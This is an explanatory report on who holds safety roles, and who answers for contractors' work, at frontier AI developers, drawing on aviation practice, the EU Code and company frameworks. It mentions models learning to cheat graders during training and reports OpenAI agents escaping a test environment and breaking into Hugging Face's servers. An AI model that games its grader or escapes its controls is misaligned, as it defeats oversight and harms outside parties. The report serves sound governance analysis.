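# Safety management roles and responsibility for contractors' work in frontier AI developers

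## Frontier AI developers, their contractors and safety management systems

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions in almost any field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples, and all three use contractors. A contractor is an outside organisation that a developer hires to do work. The term covers cloud companies, data-labelling firms, fine-tuning firms and testers, as well as any subcontractors they hire.

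*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the worst outcomes that developers plan for into three groups: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous behaviour by models that act on their own. Keeping such risks low depends partly on technical work and partly on who is responsible for checking what, which gets complicated when several companies work on the same model.

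### One model, from rented computers to release

Before the final training run, a developer plans a new model by deciding how much computing power to use, choosing the model's size and running small experiments. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that most risk management belongs in this planning period, because some protections take a long time to build and the pressure to meet a release date is still weak.

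Many developers rent some or all of their computing power from cloud companies. At the end of training, the rented machines hold the model's weights, a very large file of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Safety here depends on who can access the machines, and a developer that rents them shares control over access with the cloud company's staff and software.

Training also takes enormous quantities of text, images and code, some of which the developer collects and some of which it buys. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) defines the supply chain to include every organisation that influences a system's final output, including firms that aggregate data, host models or provide services. People must label much of the data by hand, marking what a picture shows or which of two answers is better. *How AI's Labor Supply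 Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for such work. Amazon's cloud customers can hire labellers from recommended vendors along with servers. A model learns from the labels it is given, so careless or corrupted ones can affect its behaviour.

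Fine-tuning follows the main training run. It is a shorter round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. Contractors supply experts who write and grade answers. Contractors also build training environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating if the grader gives it full marks.

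The developer then tests the model. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find software flaws or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. In red teaming, people attack the model or look for dangers that nobody had thought to measure. Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to do this, with enough time, expertise and access, and they note that developers already use external firms for red teaming and capability tests.

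Test results matter because precautions can depend on them. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. If a tester gets a score of only 50% from a model that could have scored 70%, the result doesn't trigger that requirement. The tester may also have access to a pre-release model, which often lacks the safeguards of the released version.

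At release, the model goes onto servers, often a cloud company's, where customers can use it. Filters screen inputs and outputs, and the developer checks usage logs for signs of misuse. Safety at this stage depends on the filters continuing to run and on someone reading the logs.

A contractor's mistake can do damage well before the model is released. Campos and colleagues observe that an aircraft becomes a safety risk once it starts flying, but an AI model could cause harm during training, for example by escaping its developer's control. Mistakes are also hard to trace afterwards. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let a company isolate a failure and correct it easily. A developer whose model misbehaves may be unable to tell which batch of labels, or which grader, was at fault.

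### Safety of the work and safety of the workers

The phrase "contractors' safety" can refer to the work itself (whether the labels are right, the servers secure and the tests sound) or to the job's effects on the people who do it. Aviation treats the two separately. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) that its safety management rules concern the safe operation of aircraft. Employees' health and welfare come under occupational safety law, which a different government body normally oversees.

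In AI, discussion of harm to contractors' workers is mostly about data labelling. Arends describes Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied workers in Nairobi for Meta's AI systems. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies there after Meta stopped working with it. Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. The account is based largely on what workers and their advocates said, since neither company answered a request for comment.

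Aviation safety depends on staff reporting the problems they see. One Sama worker told Arends that, after a newspaper exposé of the project, the firm looked for leakers and threatened to "deal with" them. Workers who hear such a threat will probably also keep quiet about a bad batch of labels.

### What a safety management system is

Industries with a long history of accidents build a standing organisation for safety rather than relying on the care of each engineer. The underlying reason, according to Dobbe (2025) in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, is that safety is a property of a whole system, meaning the model, the software around it, the operators and users, and the organisations they belong to. A reliable component can therefore be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe also makes the much larger claim that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron, but one can accept the reasoning about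 systems without accepting that claim.

A safety management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and checks an organisation uses to find and control the hazards of its activity. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides it into four components: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance, and safety promotion. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires every airline's system to contain all four.

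Suppose an airline hires a firm to clear ice from its aircraft in winter.

- Safety policy and objectives: the chief executive signs a policy with the objective that no aircraft takes off with ice on its wings, provides the money and staff, and tells employees how to report a problem.
- Safety risk management: the airline works out what could go wrong (a weak fluid mixture, a missed tailplane, a long wait in falling snow), judges how likely and how severe each would be, and sets controls such as a hand check of the wing and a time limit before the crew must treat the aircraft again.
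- Safety assurance: through the winter the airline inspects a sample of treated aircraft and reads the reports that come in. If the time limit proves too generous in wet snow, the problem goes back to risk management for a better control.
- Safety promotion: the airline trains people and passes on what it has learned, to the contractor's crews as well as its own.

If a contractor has no safety management system of its own, ICAO expects the airline's system to deal with the hazards the contractor brings, so the airline has to know what those hazards are. The FAA's short online guide, *Safety Management System*, advises paying special attention to authority, responsibility and communication wherever a process crosses from one department or company to another.

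The closest thing AI developers have to a safety management system is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out how it will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models. Several companies have voluntarily published one since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, and both teams come largely from the same organisation, SaferAI, so the scores measure how closely the documents meet one particular standard. They also measure only what companies wrote, and companies may do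 more or less in practice. Even so, a median of 18% is far from an aviation-style system, though Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### Responsibility and accountability

ICAO distinguishes responsibilities, which are functions and activities that a person may delegate, from accountability, which refers to obligations that nobody can delegate. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result. For example, a de-icing crew is responsible for clearing the wing, while the airline's chief executive is accountable for whether aircraft leave with clean wings.

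ICAO calls that chief executive the accountable executive, one identifiable person who controls money and staff and answers for the whole safety management system. The executive can delegate day-to-day running to a safety manager but keeps some decisions, including whether the safety policy is right, whether the system has the resources it needs and how much risk is acceptable. The executive also has final authority to stop the operation. The post is so senior because someone who can neither spend money nor halt work cannot properly answer for an accident.

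Official texts do not always follow ICAO's distinction between responsibility and accountability. Under the American rule, the accountable executive "retains ultimate responsibility" for safety performance, though by ICAO's distinction the word should be "accountability". The glossary of ICAO's own *Safety Management Manual* also defines the accountable executive as a person with "responsibility" for the system's performance. Anyone reading a contract or a company's safety framework should therefore check whether the person named could delegate the duty, whichever word the text uses.

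### The three lines model and a badly done test

One accountable executive cannot watch everything, and the managers below have their own deadlines to meet. At AI companies, it is also not always clear whether risk management is the job of the researchers and engineers or of somebody else. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) starts from this problem and proposes a scheme that many other industries already use.

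The three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for the profession, divides responsibility for risk among three roles. Managers who deliver the product are the first line; they own its risks and manage them as part of their job. Specialists in risk, security or compliance are the second line; they advise the managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit is the third line; it works independently of management and reports to the board of directors on whether the other two lines' arrangements are adequate and effective. The lines are roles rather than departments, and all three operate at once. The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged.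 The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) divides roles in a similar way.

Internal auditors independently check that risk controls exist and work, and report to the board. They call this "assurance". Aviation's "safety assurance" is broader because it includes the monitoring that an operator's staff do as part of their ordinary work.

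An invented case shows how the roles relate. A manager at a developer preparing to release a new model asks an outside firm to test whether it could help criminals break into computer networks. The firm gets four days. It tries a few dozen simple prompts, gives the model no hacking tools and reports that it found nothing alarming. The manager releases the model. Within a month, users connect it to ordinary hacking software and break into company networks.

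The testing firm was responsible for doing the tests properly, and it did them badly. Even after hiring the firm, the manager was still the risk owner, the person whose own activity creates the risk and who must keep it within limits. The manager therefore had to choose a competent firm, allow enough time and read the report critically. The risk specialists should have objected to the plan, because Campos and colleagues' standard is that testers try as hard as a real attacker would, and four days of simple prompts falls well short of it. Internal audit had to examine how the company buys and reviews outside testing, and warn the board if anyone could pass off a four-day exercise as evidence of safety. It would not normally rerun the tests. The accountable executive answers for the outcome whichever of these parties failed.

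An outside testing firm's independence depends partly on who hires it and who receives its report. Campos and colleagues place external red teaming and capability tests under audit. In the invented case, though, the manager picked the firm, set the timetable and received the report, so the firm was in effect doing part of the manager's own work. It would have been more independent if the board had hired it and received the report. The IIA treats external assurance providers as an addition to internal audit, and they may work at the request of either management or the board.

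In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal audit would give the board more accurate information about risk and give whistleblowers a point of contact. He concedes that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Recognising bad practice is hard when auditors are assessing how a frontier model was tested.

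Under aviation's distinction, a company can delegate a task to a contractor but remains accountable for the result. This leaves open who should decide how long tests should take, notice that four days is too short, and tell someone with the power to delay the release. Much of what went wrong in the invented case involved these duties. ICAO recommends formal agreements between organisations that state who monitors and manages what. AI developers have less guidance. The best-known American guide, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, deals mainly with a single organisation using a single system, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* notes that the framework mentions supply chains only in passing.

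## Who holds which safety role inside a developer

Commitment 8 of the EU Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out in detail who should do what inside a frontier AI developer. A company that signs the Code must define who manages "systemic risk" at every level, from the board to the teams that build the models. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The company must also describe these responsibilities in the safety framework it submits to the EU's AI Office.

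### The four roles in the EU Code

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also sets out one way to assign them. Under the Code, a company that does it this way is presumed to have complied. A company may assign them differently, but it has to show that its arrangement is clear enough.

Oversight belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. This body supervises the whole process of assessing and reducing risk, and it receives the auditors' conclusions. The Code neither requires it to approve each release nor gives it the power to stop one. Each company's procedures determine who must approve its safety framework and its reports on particular models.

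The executives who run the activities that create a risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. They manage risk assessments and precautions, lead the response to serious incidents, and delegate parts of this work to the managers of particular products or research areas. This is presumably because someone who gains from an early release should also have to deal with its dangers.

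At least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, is responsible for supporting the risk owners and monitoring what they do. This executive must not also run research, product development or any other business that may produce the risk.

The boundary between owning and monitoring is unclear for risk assessments. The Code lists "conducting risk assessments" under support and monitoring, but it also makes the owners responsible for managing the assessment process. One company might have the chief risk officer's staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, while another has its researchers run the tests and the chief risk officer review them. In the first company, only the auditors would be left to review the tests.

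Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, supported by an audit function and, where appropriate, outside auditors. They examine whether the company's processes are adequate and report to the board or independent council as well as to the executives whose work they examined. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

In the hypothetical four-day hacking test, the manager who hired the testing firm would report to the head of product, and the chief risk officer would be the person to object to the timetable. Nobody on the list is specifically in charge of contractors. The list includes outside auditors as possible providers of assurance, but it doesn't include firms that label data or rent out servers, so whichever executive uses such a firm's work is responsible for supervising it.

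Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because checking a large model means running it, or running other software alongside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A chief risk officer who had to ask the head of research for that much computing power would not be very independent.

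Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, a company should have a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of indicators include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are only examples, so a company can comply without showing all of them.

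### What the companies publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies had some provision for accountability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI set conditions under which they would stop a planned release, and all of these except xAI also set conditions for stopping development. Meta, for example, committed to stopping development of a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

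Such a condition depends heavily on who decides whether a model has met it. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the release decision. The framework also mentions internal audit and board oversight. Under Google DeepMind's framework of the same month, which the company has since revised, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council.

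Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the precautions in place. Its specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing the board.

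The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other companies' models. An argument based on marginal risk can justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous if no rival had anything similar, which is probably why it needs the extra approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, also treats this as an additional commitment for special cases.

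According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, an April 2026 revision to the policy gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can raise it with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the people who can receive it must be a board member.

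The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, it announced that the committee and the full board could delay a launch, as Peters reported for The Verge.

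Senior safety posts at OpenAI have changed hands quickly. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left the post of head of preparedness. He had taken over in July 2024, when OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry from the post. OpenAI said that it had put safety governance under the advisory group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that one-year terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. One-year terms also mean that anyone who wants another term needs the goodwill of the leaders they advise.

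OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules. For EU purposes, the directors of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited carry out the oversight. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of release decisions, but that framework gives the subsidiary's directors no part in those decisions. It is hard to see how the directors would stop a release that the chief executive had approved.

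The table compares the two companies' published arrangements with the EU Code's roles.

| Role or power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee; directors of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes |
| Ownership | No research or product executive specified | No research or product executive specified |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
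| Assurance | Regular internal review; roughly yearly outside review of procedure | Yearly assessment of the *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| Final release decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Board's part in that decision | Learns of it afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Can review and reverse it |
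| Contractors | Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts | Screening and training of contractors' personnel |

The two companies also account for competitors differently. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must establish that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions do not include board approval, which Anthropic requires when rivals' models play a major role in the argument.

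### How a release decision passes through OpenAI

OpenAI's model Astra reached Critical, the higher of the two risk thresholds in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, because of its hacking ability. A model that reaches High, the lower threshold, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

The process begins with automated tests, whose results staff compile into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its stricter monitoring to all use of the model with tools, as Help Net Security reported. OpenAI ran further tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold,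 which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

When a model exceeds a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or the designated person then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

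If an outside firm had tested Astra badly and reported that Astra could not break into well-protected systems, the advisory group would see that result in the Capabilities Report. The group can ask for deeper research or an independent expert's opinion, but somebody first has to notice that the test was weak. The framework directs the group to consider how sound the testing methods were, but it doesn't assign anyone to check the outside firm's work before the report reaches the group.

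OpenAI has tightened the process since July 2026, when its agents (models that act on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was coming. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

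Teams well below the chief executive can also stop some work. When monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The advisory group has less power over a release, because the leadership can go ahead without its agreement.

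### One person who answers, in aviation and in law

Like an accountable executive in aviation, OpenAI's chief executive accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision. An airline's accountable executive remains answerable for decisions delegated to someone else, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether its chief executive does.

The FAA's rule also requires the accountable executive to designate managers who coordinate the safety management system, monitor whether risk controls work and report to the executive regularly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does much of this, but also shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no procedure for when they disagree.

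American state law is much less specific than aviation rules or the EU Code. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, as quoted by METR. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The company chooses those practices, and the law doesn't require a board committee, an independent risk officer or a named accountable executive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its framework under this law, gives responsibility for compliance in the United States to a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, rather than to a named person.

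New York's RAISE Act was more demanding when the legislature first passed it in June 2025, requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

### Whether the monitors are independent

Under the EU Code's preferred arrangement, the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for research or products. Anthropic's policy does not bar its Responsible Scaling Officer from having these responsibilities. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A senior scientist understands the models and can get people's attention, both of which matter a lot in this job. But someone who holds both posts has to monitor research they help direct.

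It is harder to tell which OpenAI executive monitors systemic risk for EU purposes. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. That title combines two jobs that the Code would separate, but it doesn't show that Glaese is the executive responsible for this monitoring. It might instead be the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer or the chief compliance officer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists all three as people who may propose changes to it, but doesn't specify which of them monitors the research and product teams.

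Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published scheme provides for an internal audit function that reports to the board. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. The reviewer could confirm that the right people had read a Risk Report without checking whether the tests behind it were sound. OpenAI's yearly assessment covers whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has adhered to the EU Code. The legal department has a large part in this assessment and can judge compliance, but it would need help to evaluate a hacking test.

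Both schemes cover contractors only briefly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews "major contracts" for consistency with the policy, and the policy's example is a deployment partnership, in which another company offers Anthropic's models to customers. An order for training data or a four-day test might be too small to count as major. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions contractors only as people the company screens and trains to guard against insider threats. Neither company names anyone responsible for the quality of contractors' work.

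The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the most recent outside rating, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in July. For earlier editions, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts graded each company in several areas, including governance and accountability. The panel relied on its own judgement, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks against fixed criteria. Under both methods, companies that publish more give assessors more to credit. The 2026 index praises OpenAI's external testing and recommends that the company remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

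That recommendation conflicts with aviation practice if it means the group should make the final decision. An accountable executive who must accept a committee's decision cannot fully answer for the result. A narrower rule would avoid this problem by letting the chief executive stop any release but requiring the board's approval to go ahead against the group's advice. Anthropic already has something similar for arguments about marginal risk.

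### Does dividing the roles dilute responsibility?

The EU Code's scheme is a version of the three lines model, with a board committee above it. The case for the model starts from conflicts of interest. A head of product under pressure to release will tend to read doubtful test results favourably, even in good faith. Another executive without that pressure may read them differently, but can also make mistakes or get too friendly with the product team, so the model also includes auditors.

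The main objection is that when several people check a decision, each can leave the hard work to the others. For example, a product manager might release a model because the risk officer did not object, while the risk officer assumed that the testing firm was competent and the auditors confirmed only that everyone had signed the form. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found similar problems in British banks. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the three lines of defence had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who ran the business.

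The UK kept the separation of roles and, from 2016, required banks to identify the senior manager who answers for each important area. The EU Code does part of this by assigning ownership to particular executives and giving the monitor executive rank and their own resources. Its weak point is the overlap in who conducts risk assessments, the kind of blurred boundary the Commission described. A company could fix this by writing down who commissions, who reviews and who can reject each important test, with one accountable executive above them.

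### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Defining safety roles in writing is of little use if the people in them fear for their jobs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026: Tomek Korbak, who was on the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. None of them held one of the senior posts that the EU Code describes, but the people in those posts depend on the kind of work they did.

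The dispute concerns the dismissed researchers' dealings with outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let staff from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to investigate, with Korbak as their technical contact. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He says talking to METR was part of his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

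OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not publicly explain what else it involved.

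On 8 October the three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee and other safety bodies at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep letting its researchers talk openly with outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, objects that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that staff will judge the company by what happens to the next person who speaks up. The post is critical of OpenAI, but this objection holds even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

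It is unclear from the public evidence why OpenAI dismissed them. A company must be able to act against an employee who leaks secrets, and it may have legal reasons for withholding details. But colleagues who don't know what conduct led to the dismissals may avoid even harmless contact with outside testers. The letter therefore also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such rules would help the testers too, who rely on people like Korbak to explain what they are looking at.

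The EU Code would not clearly protect an employee in this position, because its example of a company that does not retaliate concerns information for the authorities, and METR is a private organisation. The professional standards for internal auditors offer stronger protection, at least to the head of internal audit, because the board, not just management, has a say in appointing and removing that person. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require the board's consent to remove them or to dismiss the researchers who supply their evidence.

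## How safety roles change with the size of the organisation

A company with thousands of employees can give each safety role to a different executive. In a company of 40, the person who directs research may also hire the outside testers and read their report. Regulators allow for this in different ways. The EU simplifies the roles for companies with few employees and low turnover. The California and New York laws cover only developers that use very large amounts of computing power in training, and impose most duties only on those with high revenue. Aviation authorities consider what an operator does and how many people that takes. The choice of measure matters in AI because a small team with enough computing power can train a dangerous model.

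### The EU's size limits

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer currently has systemic-risk duties under the EU's AI Act once training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). These duties apply whatever the developer's size, which affects only how it may organise the work.

According to the Council of the EU's summary (2025), a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees and either a yearly turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Council gives the limits for the next class up, the small mid-cap enterprise (SMC), as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million on the balance sheet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, ties the AI Act to both definitions.

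The SMC class exists because companies that outgrew the SME limit used to face a sudden jump in their obligations, which the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* calls a cliff edge. On 24 November 2026 the Parliament approved raising the SMC limit to 1,000 employees for several other laws. According to Entrevue's *European Union*, the Council still has to adopt the change. The AI Act isn't on the list of affected laws in Italpress' *Il Parlamento europeo dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"*, so the limit for AI developers remains 750.

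Some rich companies can fit within these limits. A developer with 200 employees, hardly any customers and €1 billion of investors' money could count as an SME, because low turnover is enough. Outsourcing also makes it easier to qualify, since a developer that pays outside firms for the work of 2,000 labellers has far fewer employees on paper than one that hires the labellers itself.

### Simplified roles under the EU Code

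The EU Code changes three of its four roles for SMEs and SMCs, leaving ownership the same. One board member may take the main responsibility for oversight, instead of the committee or independent council in the standard scheme. At least one executive must be assigned to support and monitor risk management. The board periodically assesses risk management itself rather than relying on an internal audit function, for example by approving the company's assessment of its own safety framework.

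The change to monitoring may be the most important. Under the standard scheme, the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's text doesn't repeat this condition in its sentence on SMEs and SMCs, so a company of 700 people could argue that its head of research may monitor research. The AI Office could reasonably answer that the scheme counts as compliance only when a company applies it "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, and that a very dangerous model might require separate people for the two roles, whatever the company's size.

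The board's periodic assessment is also weaker than an audit. A board that merely approves management's assessment relies entirely on management's account, unless a director has the time and knowledge to investigate further.

Smaller companies may also put less detail into the Model Report, the document on a model's risks that a developer sends to the AI Office, and may ask the Office for help with outside evaluations. The standard for the tests themselves is the same for companies of any size. Testers should be qualified, and the Code gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations, so the four-day hacking test in the earlier example would be too short at a start-up too.

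Other duties depend on how hazardous the model is. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is no more capable or risky than one that has already been fully assessed. The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. Companies of any size can use both exemptions.

It is unclear how many companies will use the simplified roles. The experts who led drafting of the Code wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If the threshold stays the same, more small companies will probably have models that pass it.

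### Revenue and computing power in American law

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same two thresholds, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and a large frontier developer if its revenue in the previous calendar year also exceeded $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the operations include the developer's later fine-tuning and the revenue includes that of affiliates.

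A developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under either law. Once New York's law takes effect in January, a developer above that figure but below the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. It won't have to register with the state, publish a safety framework, make the fuller release disclosures required of large developers, or send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that California also requires only large developers to publish a framework. A smaller developer can therefore train an extremely capable model without telling the public who manages its safety.

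According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment replaced New York's original definition of large developers, which was based on computing power, with the revenue threshold. Revenue shows reasonably well what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of what its model can do. The threshold can also miss a start-up that trains a dangerous model in its first year, because the company has no revenue from the year before.

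These laws don't cover most contractors either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. A small testing firm therefore has no duties of its own under the RAISE Act, even if a developer's whole case for releasing a model depends on the firm's report.

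California may still change which companies are covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces as it implements Senate Bill 53.

### How aviation scales its rules

ICAO requires a safety management system to suit the operator's size and the complexity of its products or services. A small operator may give the safety manager other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interest.

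The American rule on safety management systems, 14 CFR Part 5, has applied to airlines since 2018. In 2024 the FAA extended it to charter and commuter operators, air-tour companies and some manufacturers, partly because Congress had told it to, according to the US Department of Transportation. The extension covers almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air-tour companies, according to NBAA (2024), the trade association for business aviation. The FAA gave operators 36 months from 28 May 2024 to comply, up from the 24 months it had proposed, according to its *Significant Part 5 Changes*.

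Many of the new operators are tiny. The trade association NATA's *Member Update* reports that the FAA agreed that parts of its proposal were impractical or illogical for a business with a single pilot. The final rule therefore exempts such businesses from thirteen requirements, which the FAA (2025) describes as mainly about internal communication and management duties. For example, a sole employee has no use for a confidential reporting channel. The pilot must still look for hazards and control them.

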